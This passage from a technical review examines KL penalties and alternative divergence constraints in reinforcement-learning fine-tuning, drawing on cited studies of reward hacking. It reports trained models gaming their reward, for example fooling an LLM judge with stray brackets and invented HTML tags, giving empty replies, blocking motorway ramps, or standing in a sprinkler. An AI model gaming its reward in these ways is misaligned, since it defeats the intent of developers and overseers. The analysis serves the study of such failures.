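Much of the change has to do with rewards that a program can check, as is often possible in mathematics and programming. Developers trust these rewards more and want the model to move further from the base model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that the developers of two openly released models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, dropped the penalty. The developers of a third, Kimi K2, kept it for stability. DAPO, the recipe used to train one of the models in *Sparse but Critical*, also has no KL term. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, set the KL coefficient to zero and describe this as following recent advances.

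A small penalty is still common when the reward comes from a learned reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried six penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.2 when training models to summarise forum posts. The best was 0.01 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 0.04 for image generators.

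These penalties are weak. With a penalty coefficient of λ, a behaviour with base probability p becomes likely once it gains more than about λ · ln(1/p) in reward. The table shows roughly how low p can be for a gain of one unit to be enough.

| Coefficient λ | Base probability from which one unit of reward lifts a behaviour to about 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 1 in 72 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |
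| 0.001 | 1 in 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0 | anything above zero |

With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, the best policy would adopt almost any rewarded behaviour that the base model has not completely ruled out. Reward model scores can also differ by several units, which makes the same coefficient an even weaker constraint. If the trained model does not adopt such behaviours, it is because training failed to find them.

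A stated coefficient can also make the constraint look stronger than it is. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm on which many of these recipes are based, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not divide the KL term, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1, a λ of 0.04 acts like 0.02 if half the group succeeds. If one response in a group of 24 succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.2 and λ acts like 0.008. The penalty is therefore weaker when only one response in the group has found a new way to earn reward, whether that is a good solution or an exploit.

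He et al. noticed a related problem. Images for the same prompt often get nearly equal rewards, so the division magnifies meaningless differences. They trained an image generator, without a KL penalty, on how accurately it rendered written text. Removing the division raised its score on HPSv3, a measure of human preference not used in training, from 8.11 to 8.32. The generator had scored 9.70 before this training, so most of the decline remained.

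OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the KL penalty coefficients, if any, used to train their current flagship models, so the open recipes don't show whether the most capable systems have a KL penalty. A developer may also use several restraints together. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined a KL penalty with further imitation training on ordinary text, to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tasks. Like any imitation training, this does little to stop a model from adding behaviour that the text never contains.

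The reference model is also not always a pure predictor. Ono and colleagues penalise distance from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, which fits the theory well, but Ackermann and colleagues start their mathematics experiments from versions of Qwen2.5 already tuned to follow instructions. If that tuning included reinforcement learning, a model can stay close to this reference and still keep any exploits that tuning introduced.

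### Limits on each step do not limit the total

Recipes without a KL penalty towards the base model usually still limit each update. One common method is *clipping*, which compares each sampled token's new probability with its probability when the response was generated. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the objective stops rewarding further movement. Other methods penalize KL divergence from the latest version of the policy, which generated the current batch of responses.

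Such limits keep learning stable, but they move along with the policy. Qu and colleagues prove a simple result for an idealised version in which every update finds the exact optimum under a penalty towards the latest policy. After t updates, the policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( t · r(y)/λ ).

This is the optimum under a single penalty, with coefficient λ/t, for diverging from the base model. As t grows, the policy approaches the highest reward available, however small each step is.

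The software assistant is an example of how updates add up. Under the base model, it deletes files immediately 1% of the time, and the proxy reward for doing so is 1. Each update below uses λ = 1, which looks strict.

| Updates so far | Probability of deleting at once | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
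| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.6 |

Each of the ten updates moves the policy by at most 0.13 nats, and together they sum to about 0.5 nats. The final policy is still 4.6 nats from the base model, because the sum of the KL divergences between successive policies doesn't limit the divergence between the first and last. A developer who monitored only the individual updates would not notice how far the policy had moved.

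Clipping has the same limitation. If each update could raise a token's probability by at most 20%, going from 1% to 60% would take 23 updates. With an upper limit of 28%, as in some versions of DAPO, it would take 17. Ono and colleagues train for 500 or 2,000 steps. Clipping also has no effect if there is only one update per batch of responses, as in the training by Ackermann and colleagues, because the ratio is still 1 when they compute the gradient.

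Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, provides evidence that such anchors matter for learning. His method multiplies the current probability of each sampled response by an exponential of its score, then trains the policy to match the result. On a toy task with sequences of ten symbols, where the network gets a reward only if the whole sequence is right, the method ended with an error rate of 7.4%. When Kaddour removed the current probabilities from the formula, the error rate rose above 99%. Dropping the KL penalty from GRPO raised its error rate on sequences of seven symbols from 14.5% to 66.6%. The task has no trusted demonstrator, so these results are about stability. They give developers a good reason to keep some KL term, but an anchor to the latest policy can provide that stability.

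### What a penalty does about overoptimisation

Much of the evidence on KL penalties comes from a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward and labels the data used to train a proxy reward model. Researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and measure its gold score. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls. Ackermann and colleagues cite the same work as finding that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

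In their 2026 experiments, Ono and colleagues measured this pattern by having the gold model choose between each model's summaries and human-written ones. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 15.7% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. When it was trained with a coefficient of 0.01, its win rate peaked at 55.8% and fell to 21.0% by the end. During training, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own summaries dropped towards 50%, the level of random guessing. At a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to its starting point but limited what it could learn.

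The gold score peaked when the policy was about 100 nats from the base model. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so this is nearly two nats per token. It is also five times the larger budget that Cohen and colleagues set for a whole conversation. A policy 100 nats from the base model can produce with certainty an event that the base model would produce once in 3 × 10⁴³ attempts. A developer who tunes λ for the best summaries, which is reasonable when poor summaries are the problem to be solved, will therefore choose a constraint far too loose to exclude rare disasters.

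Overoptimisation was not inevitable. With a coefficient of 0.01, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 35.6% to 89.9% on the same task, but fell from 47.9% to 42.3% on more general instructions. Ono and colleagues suspect that small reward models become inaccurate sooner as the policy changes.

The paper's own method adjusts for unreliable rewards. For each response, it calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to move the score from one side of the average to the other. Responses whose scores could easily cross the average get less weight in the update, and sometimes a negative weight. The Pythia model trained this way finished at 60.0%, though it too collapsed at a coefficient of 0.001. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest summaries worked nearly as well, at 57.6%. The largest gains therefore came from making the proxy reward more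 reliable, and the KL penalty was a useful supplement.

Ackermann and colleagues also try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a proxy score that jumps sharply between them is probably wrong. Their *gradient regularisation* subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient, which is the rate at which expected reward changes as the model's weights change. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward without using the base model.

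They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one condition, a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model that was given the correct answer scored them from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models answered correctly.

| Model size and source of reward | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
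|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion, program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion, language-model judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion, language-model judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty did not improve results and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. This explains why developers of reasoning models dropped it. When the judge could be fooled, the model stayed useful with the penalty but lost the ability to solve the problems without it. Models trained without regularisation learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

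Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but it relies on exploits being narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method might lead the policy to a broad region where the proxy is wrong. The silent teacher may have been in such a region. Empty replies earned a neutral score whatever their spacing, so small changes to the policy probably wouldn't have lowered its reward much.

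### Resetting the reference policy

Some recipes keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current trained policy. Advocates of these *reference resets* argue that the penalty otherwise grows until it outweighs the reward and learning stops. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in theory, resets only weaken the penalty. The optimal policy after k rounds is the same as under a single penalty towards the original model, with the coefficient reduced from λ to λ/k. This matches Qu and colleagues' result for individual updates.

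Resets did better than any weaker penalty. On the summarisation task, the Pythia model reached a higher gold score with resets than with any fixed coefficient. Its win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. Of the three other models, two improved with resets, by 8 and 16 points, and the third stayed about the same. Lowering the coefficient gradually during training also worked less well than resets.

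The theory describes the optimum, but the benefit seems to come from the path training takes. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradients were large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradients shrank as training continued, and the proxy's errors on the policy's summaries fell too. The next round then started from a policy whose summaries the proxy scored more accurately. The measurements fit this account, but they come from one model and show only a correlation.

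The advantage of resets is also less general than the summarisation results suggest. On general instructions, resets beat a fixed penalty by 0.5 points for the smallest of three models but lost by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the other two. Results also vary widely between setups. The 62.2% for a fixed penalty is far above the 21.0% that Ono and colleagues report for the same model, task and gold reward model, so the choice of reward-model data or stopping point may matter as much as the regulariser.

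Resets make a KL penalty almost useless as the kind of safeguard Cohen and colleagues analyse. If the policy has picked up a bad behaviour by the time of a reset, the new reference includes it, and the penalty then makes it harder to unlearn. The higher gold scores show that resets can improve typical outputs, but the policy may still be moving further from the behaviour of the people the original base model imitated.

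### Which predictions training changes

*Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning left most next-token predictions nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. It also compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, one trained with clipping that let a token's probability rise by up to 20% in one update and the other with a limit of 28%. With the tighter limit, training changed fewer predictions, but it changed the most affected ones by more. The changes under this limit were concentrated where the base model's *entropy* was high, meaning it had spread its probability over many tokens. With the looser limit, a larger share of the changes overrode predictions the base model had been confident about.

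A limit on the ratio would produce this effect. If the base model gives a token a probability of 40%, a relative increase of 28% raises it to 51%. If the base model is confident in another token and gives this one 0.1%, the same increase raises it to only 0.128%. Displacing a confident prediction therefore takes many successive increases, so a higher limit helps most when the base model is confident.

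The tighter version does not establish that training exploits the base model's uncertainty, because entropy combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and an overconfident model can have low entropy even in an unfamiliar situation. The words at the most altered positions included many ordinary function words and terms that organise an argument, while numerals and operators dominated the positions that hardly changed. This looks more like choosing between familiar ways to proceed than entering unfamiliar situations. Testing whether training exploits the base model's uncertainty would require a measure of epistemic uncertainty, for example from joint predictions.

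Even if training changes only a minority of predictions, the changes can add up to a large divergence from the base model. About 17% of predictions changed noticeably in the model trained with DAPO. In a response of 5,000 tokens that is 850 positions, and if the KL divergence at those positions averaged only 0.1 nats, the total would be 85 nats. The researchers measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Making a token certain yields about 0.67 if its base probability was 1% and 0.69 if it was one in a million, while the KL divergences are 4.6 and 13.8 nats. The bounded measure suits a study of where training acts, but it doesn't show how improbable the new behaviour was under the base model.

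### Penalising only the doubtful samples

A uniform KL penalty restrains good changes along with bad ones, so He and colleagues apply it only to samples whose reward seems uncertain. Their method, GARDO, ranks the images in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, and treats an image's reward as uncertain if the image ranks far higher under the proxy than under the others. It applies the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, to roughly the most uncertain 10% of images. It also periodically resets the reference policy and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

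The next table shows results after 600 steps of training to render written text. In both runs with a KL penalty, He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Text accuracy (proxy) | HPSv3 preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| Penalty of 0.01 on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |

GARDO learned the task almost as well as the unpenalised version and kept the images as appealing as before. On a second task, composing scenes from several objects, it matched the unpenalised version's proxy score of 0.95, but the preference score fell from 9.70 to 9.27. A uniform penalty preserved the preference score on that task but scored 14 points lower on the proxy. The comparison uses HPSv3 because two of the study's other quality measures are also the reward models that determine which images GARDO penalises,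 so they are not independent checks.

GARDO's gate penalises behaviour when the reward is uncertain, but the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe comes from the base model's uncertainty about the demonstrator. If every reward model gives a high score to a behaviour that no trusted person would engage in, the gate does not penalise it. Ono and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that groups of reward models still fail when all members wrongly favour the same outputs. In Ono and colleagues' own test on the Pythia model, a method that combined three reward models and penalised disagreement ended at 6.1%, below the untrained model.

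A gate to stop a model from exploiting the base model's uncertainty would strengthen the penalty where the base model has epistemic uncertainty. Vassoyan and colleagues weakened the penalty there to help GPT-2 learn addition, so a safety gate would prevent some of that learning. Results from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. When they trained generators to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten, the generators succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a uniform penalty of 0.04.

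### Whether training stays close anyway

Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to stay near the base model even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own responses and so can only reinforce what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this constraint because it trains a model to reproduce text from elsewhere. *Sparse but Critical* supports this contrast. It found that supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model changed far more predictions than reinforcement learning did, and that these changes occurred throughout the response.

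Sampling offers some protection, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. A run that generates half a million responses has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion. But the protection fails if partial versions of the behaviour are also rewarded. Suppose an exploit needs four unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, so that the complete exploit has a probability of one in 100 million. If the first choice alone raises the reward, training makes it common. The second then turns up often enough to be reinforced, and the others can follow in the same way. Mutual silence in the teacher experiment could develop this way, because each additional empty reply left room for more replies. The models that learned to fool a judge with brackets also show that learning from its own responses doesn't protect a model enough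 when the reward is easy to exploit.

The KL term adds up over tokens, which partly supports the intuition that it constrains wording more than plans. An odd style that diverges by 0.1 nats per token adds 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. A bad plan that the base model would adopt one time in a million adds 13.8 nats when the trained model adopts it, and very little afterwards if the base model can predict how such a plan continues. The penalty's success against the brackets and HTML tags fits this pattern, since they make the text itself strange.

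The coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* is a partial counterexample. A model can exploit a grading program without writing strange prose, yet a strong enough KL penalty suppressed this behavior, though it also prevented nearly all the improvement in accuracy. The sweeps by Ono and by Ackermann and their colleagues measure overall quality, so we can't tell from them whether a moderate coefficient removes fluent exploits as effectively as those that look like gibberish.

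## Other ways to measure distance from the base model

The constraints described so far all measure distance by KL divergence, and several researchers have proposed replacing it. Whether a replacement helps depends on why the KL constraint failed. It can fail because the proxy reward contains rare but enormous errors, even if the base policy copies the demonstrators perfectly. It can also fail because the base policy gives too much probability to actions the demonstrators would never take, even if the reward has no extreme values. Cohen and colleagues study the second failure, with a utility that always lies between 0 and 1, so a remedy for extreme rewards may do nothing to prevent it.

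### Rare but enormous errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. Its results depend on whether X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example, since a single day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

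They prove (Theorem 1) that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a limit on KL divergence does not bound the average reward. For any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that limit.

One such policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t and keeps everything else in proportion. Those rewards all exceed t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

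The table shows this for c = 10, so the average reward rises by about 10 or more in every row. It covers a heavy-tailed case, where the base probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and a case that is not heavy-tailed, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under the new policy | Nats if the base probability is 1/t³ | Nats if the base probability is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
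| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 10.0 |

A further theorem extends this to language models, where each action adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, it can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. A policy can therefore get unlimited proxy reward while its true utility stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the result implies only that training achieves nothing useful, not that the policy does any harm.

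Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which X and V are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The true utility of the best policy then rises without limit as λ shrinks. For example, if V and X are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and 3, optimizing under a KL penalty shifts the mean of each by its variance divided by λ. At λ = 0.1, the proxy reward rises by 100, of which 90 is error and 10 is real improvement, and the real improvement keeps growing as the penalty weakens.

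This seems to contradict the experiments on overoptimisation, in which true quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption is what fails in practice, because text that exploits an error in the reward model may also have features people dislike. They show how little it takes to break the result. Let V follow a standard Gaussian, and let the error be zero on average for every value of V but occur only where V is between −1 and 1. Selecting outputs with ever higher proxy reward then stops improving true quality, because nearly all the extreme scores come from outputs of middling quality. (They put the limiting quality at 0. The calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way it stops rising.)

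Theorem 1 also shows only that bad policies exist within a KL limit. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training increases the reward and the KL divergence together, which may improve true utility. They are more worried about a hard cap, or a controller that keeps the KL divergence near a fixed target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Suppose a policy under a cap can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the reward is large, the policy can get more reward by giving up some quality, which lets it make its exploits more extreme without exceeding the cap.

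### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately Gaussian, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed, but random tokens are an unrealistic base policy.

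Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so they also used an optimisation method designed for finding adversarial prompts. The highest-scoring text it found for Starling was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it is not a useful exploit.

These tests make catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely explanation for overoptimisation in those two models. They don't rule it out elsewhere, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and the models are small by current standards. A light-tailed reward also suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. Rewards from the outside world, such as a trading agent's profits, could easily be heavy-tailed.

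Developers can prevent the problem by limiting the reward, but this can also remove useful incentives. For example, if a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond some profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses. Limiting the reward also doesn't fix the problem with the base policy.

### Four measures on one scale

The failure that remains starts with a bad behaviour to which the base policy gives some small probability p. A natural test of any constraint is how probable the trained policy can make that behaviour. Three alternatives to KL divergence are worth putting through it:

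- *Chi-squared divergence* is the average of the ratio π/π₀ over the trained policy's own outputs, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio.
- A *ratio cap* of R forbids the trained policy from making any output more than R times as probable as it is under π₀.
- *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that π has moved from some outputs to others.

Suppose the base model produces a behaviour with small probability p. A KL budget of b allows the trained model to produce it with probability roughly b/ln(1/p), or somewhat more. A chi-squared budget of c allows a probability of about √(cp), a ratio cap of R allows Rp, and a total variation budget of v allows v + p.

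The budgets are in different units, so a KL budget of 10 can't be meaningfully compared with a ratio cap of 10. One way to compare the measures is to choose budgets that allow the same useful improvement. Suppose the designers want training to be able to raise the probability of some good behaviour from 10% under the base policy to 100%. The table gives the smallest budget of each kind that allows this, and the highest probability that the same budget allows for a bad behaviour. A base probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, is the weight of the reward-seeking programs in the 20-bit example of Theorem 1.

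| Measure | Budget needed for the good behaviour | Highest probability of a bad behaviour with p = 2⁻²⁰ | With p = 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20% | 9% |
| Chi-squared | 9 | 0.29% | 1 in 350,000 |
| Ratio cap | 10 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 110 billion |
| Total variation | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |

The KL approximation gives 17% in the first row, a little below the exact figure. The bounds differ greatly because each depends on p differently. When the bad behaviour becomes a million times rarer under the base policy, the total variation bound stays the same, the KL bound halves, the chi-squared bound falls by a factor of a thousand, and the bound from the ratio cap falls by a factor of a million.

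### Why total variation does worse than KL

Total variation depends on how much probability the policy moves, not on where it moves it. Moving 10% of the probability to an action that careful people often take uses 0.1 of the budget, and so does moving it to an action they never take. A reward-maximising policy will therefore move as much probability as it can to the action with the highest reward.

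Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, under a total variation constraint, an action can become more probable only if it is optimal for the proxy reward, even when the base policy is the trusted policy itself. The proof is by contradiction. If a suboptimal action had become more probable, moving a small amount of its probability to an optimal action would raise the expected reward. The total variation distance would not increase, because the reduction at the first action would offset the increase at the second. The original policy was therefore not the best one within the constraint.

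KL divergence has an advantage over total variation. If the demonstrators never delete files without asking and π₀ copies them exactly, any finite KL budget rules out such deletions, whereas a total variation budget of 0.1 allows them up to 10% of the time.

Unlike KL divergence, total variation satisfies the triangle inequality. If π is within 0.1 of the base model and the base model is within 0.07 of the demonstrators, then π is within 0.17 of the demonstrators. The base model's ignorance therefore adds at most 0.07 to the distance. But a policy within 0.17 of a careful person can still cause a disaster in up to 17% of episodes, so this bound gives little protection. A limit of 0.001 would make disasters rare, but training could then improve the outcome of only about one episode in a thousand.

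### Chi-squared divergence and errors in the reward model

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) base their argument for chi-squared divergence on how developers train reward models. People compare pairs of responses sampled from the base policy, so the reward model learns to be accurate on average for that policy's responses, but it may be wrong about responses the policy seldom gives. Its accuracy on the trained policy's responses depends on how well the base policy's responses *cover* them.

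Chi-squared divergence bounds the average error under π, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the root-mean-square error under π₀ multiplied by √(1 + χ²). KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which has a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy and which it overrates by 100. Its root-mean-square error under the base policy is 0.1. A policy limited to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats can give that response 20% of its probability and gain 20 units of false reward on average, while a policy limited to a chi-squared divergence of 9 can gain about 0.3.

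The same reasoning applies to heavy-tailed errors if their variance under the base policy is finite. The first row of the earlier table on heavy tails has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the chi-squared divergence is even larger in later rows. If the variance is infinite, chi-squared divergence can fail as KL does.

When the constraint is a penalty, the difference is between exponential and linear growth. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to about exp(1/λ). Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared term reduces this to about 1 + 1/λ, up to a constant. At λ = 0.1 the factors are 22,026 and 11. In the software assistant example, where π₀ deletes files at once 1% of the time, a KL penalty at that λ raised the probability to 99.6%. A chi-squared penalty with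 the same coefficient raises it to 11%. (This uses the definition of Huang and colleagues, who halve the chi-squared divergence.)

They illustrate the benefit with a problem that has four possible responses. The base policy gives a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. A common worthless response makes up the rest. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The data then can't be used to distinguish the two, and the reward model may score the worthless one higher.

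Suppose it does, and λ = 0.1. The best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.20, below the base policy's 0.255. Under their mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties, the policy gives that response 3% of the time and the decent one 93% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.47. It misses the excellent response, but the data didn't identify that response.

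### Results on summarisation

Huang and colleagues build this into *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly from preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the log ratio ln(π/π₀) determines the reward up to a constant. Their method, χPO, replaces the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, a one-line change to the code. They prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match another policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent.

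They tested both methods on summarising forum posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Coefficient | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
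| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, in the top row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen coefficient or too much training, although even χPO lost quality after four epochs at the larger coefficient. This advantage is partly due to χPO being a stricter constraint at the same coefficient, and its trained policy also stayed closer to the base policy in KL divergence. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal divergence.

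The coverage argument also takes the base policy as given. It addresses how to limit the damage from a reward model that is wrong about rare responses, and it assumes that future prompts resemble those in the data. It offers little assurance for prompts unlike any in the data, where the base policy's own prediction of what a trusted person would do may be a guess.

### Measuring the situations a policy reaches

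*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also recommends chi-squared divergence, but applies it to the two policies' *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the situations it reaches and the actions it takes in them over time. Penalties in language-model training usually compare the policies' choices in each situation instead.

One of their test environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin the policy controls. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step diverges little from the base policy in its actions. Over time, the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, so the policy diverges widely from the base policy in glucose levels.

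Their main theorem connects the occupancy measure to true reward. They call a proxy good if it correlates with the true reward, with correlation r, over the situations and actions the base policy visits. They say *reward hacking* has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Theorem 5.1 states that

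gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

In the proof, the proxy is r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving to a new policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.5, then the true reward has risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If r = 0.5 and the other figures stay the same, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

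Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a general guarantee of this kind, because one unusual action can lead to a completely different set of situations.

They tested the idea in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. An unconstrained policy learned to block the motorway's entry ramps with its self-driving cars, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. The third setting was the insulin simulation. The fourth was a small grid world where a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered. The fifth was a language-model task, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger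 one as the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so a negative number closer to zero is an improvement.

| Setting | Base policy | No constraint | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
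| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not applicable |

Switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference when the penalty applied to actions. In the language-model task, the improvement was smaller than the spread between KL runs. Applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the insulin and tomato settings, and gave the only clear improvement on the base policy in the pandemic setting. However, the results depended on how occupancy was measured. In the traffic setting, a version that measured situations without actions scored −2.18, hardly better than the base policy.

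The figures are also too favorable to every method, because the researchers report each method's results with the coefficient that did best on the true reward, which real designers can't see. Theorem 5.1 suggests a coefficient, but calculating it requires the correlation r. Chi-squared occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients than penalties on actions, so a poor guess does less harm.

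For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the occupancy and action penalties are the same, so the last cell is empty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Nobody can calculate an occupancy divergence directly in a large environment, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish situations reached by one policy from those reached by the other, and estimate the divergence from its output. The penalty on an agent would therefore depend on that network detecting when the agent had reached an unusual situation.

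An occupancy penalty does affect the incentive to move to situations where the base model is uncertain. Suppose the delivery vehicle's base policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time on the unmarked track. A trained policy that spent half its time there would have a chi-squared occupancy divergence of about 2,500, regardless of how uncertain π₀ was about driving on the track. A KL penalty on actions adds only the 4.6 nats for turning onto the track and little for staying there.

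The same penalty also keeps the agent out of unfamiliar situations where it could do more good than the base policy ever does. If the environment itself puts the vehicle on the track, the base policy ends up there too, so the occupancy divergence stays small and the penalty has no effect on the decision to go there. Kwa and colleagues add that their result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so changing what the constraint compares does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed rewards.

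### Quantilisation as a cap on the probability ratio

Cohen and colleagues mention a closely related approach, *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor studied in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's possible outputs by reward and samples one from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 10%, one could sample a thousand plans from π₀, keep the hundred with the highest reward, and choose one of those at random.

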